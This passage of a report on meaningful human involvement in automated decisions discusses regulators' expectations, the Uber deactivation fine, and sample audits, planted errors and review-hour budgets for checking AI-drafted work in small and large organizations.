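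Under the draft, an audit of 400 decisions also wouldn't count as human involvement in the thousands that the auditors never saw. That would hold even if auditing a sample catches more errors than asking people to approve each action, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts for high volumes of limited and mostly reversible actions. Nobody has yet tested that prediction directly.

A high approval rate doesn't settle the legal question either. According to Data Protection Report, an organization's monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition is essential because a careful reviewer of a good system will also agree with it almost always. A record that the reviewer opened the claim file is better evidence of genuine assessment than her approval, and a measured catch rate is better still.

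Many organizations may struggle to produce such evidence. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement. The penalties can be large, at least in the EU. *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026) reports a fine of €825 million over automated systems that deactivated drivers' accounts. Uber fundamentally disagrees with the ruling, calls the fine disproportionate and says that people are now involved in deactivation decisions. Indicators like these could help to test whether they are.

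### A minimum programme

For example, a small office where six people use 200 AI drafts a month should start by listing the AI tools they use, including those on their own phones, and promise not to punish anyone for what they report. Each quarter, it can compare the hours available for review with the hours that full checks would take. Each month, someone who didn't review the drafts should compare 25 randomly chosen accepted ones with their sources, which takes a little over three hours at eight minutes each. If these checks find no errors in 300 drafts over a year, the office can be fairly confident that at most 1% of accepted drafts are wrong, provided that the AI and the work haven't changed much. Working without the AI for one day a quarter will give the office a rough idea of what work would stop if the AI were unavailable.

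A team of six can probably do without planted errors, because everyone would soon know who was planting them. Its override rate is hardly worth tracking either, since a few drafts would change it noticeably.

A large organization needs more, because its managers can't see the work directly and small error rates affect many people. For a department like the one in the example, a reasonable quarterly minimum would be:

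| Measurement | Amount per quarter | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of accepted drafts | 400 | 53 |
| Audit of overrides | 100 | 13 |
| Planted errors, at half an hour each to prepare | 60 | 33 |
| Closed cases, half with AI and half without | 12 per reviewer | 19 |

This adds up to about 118 hours, or 8% of the 1,440 hours the team spends on review each quarter. The department should also run the capacity test every month and log whether reviewers open the claim file. Once a year, it could schedule two days without the AI and have an outside firm survey the staff. Specialists from another department should carry out the audits.

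If the department can take only one of these measurements, it should audit a random sample of both accepted drafts and overrides, because no other measurement provides the error, catch and false override rates from real work.
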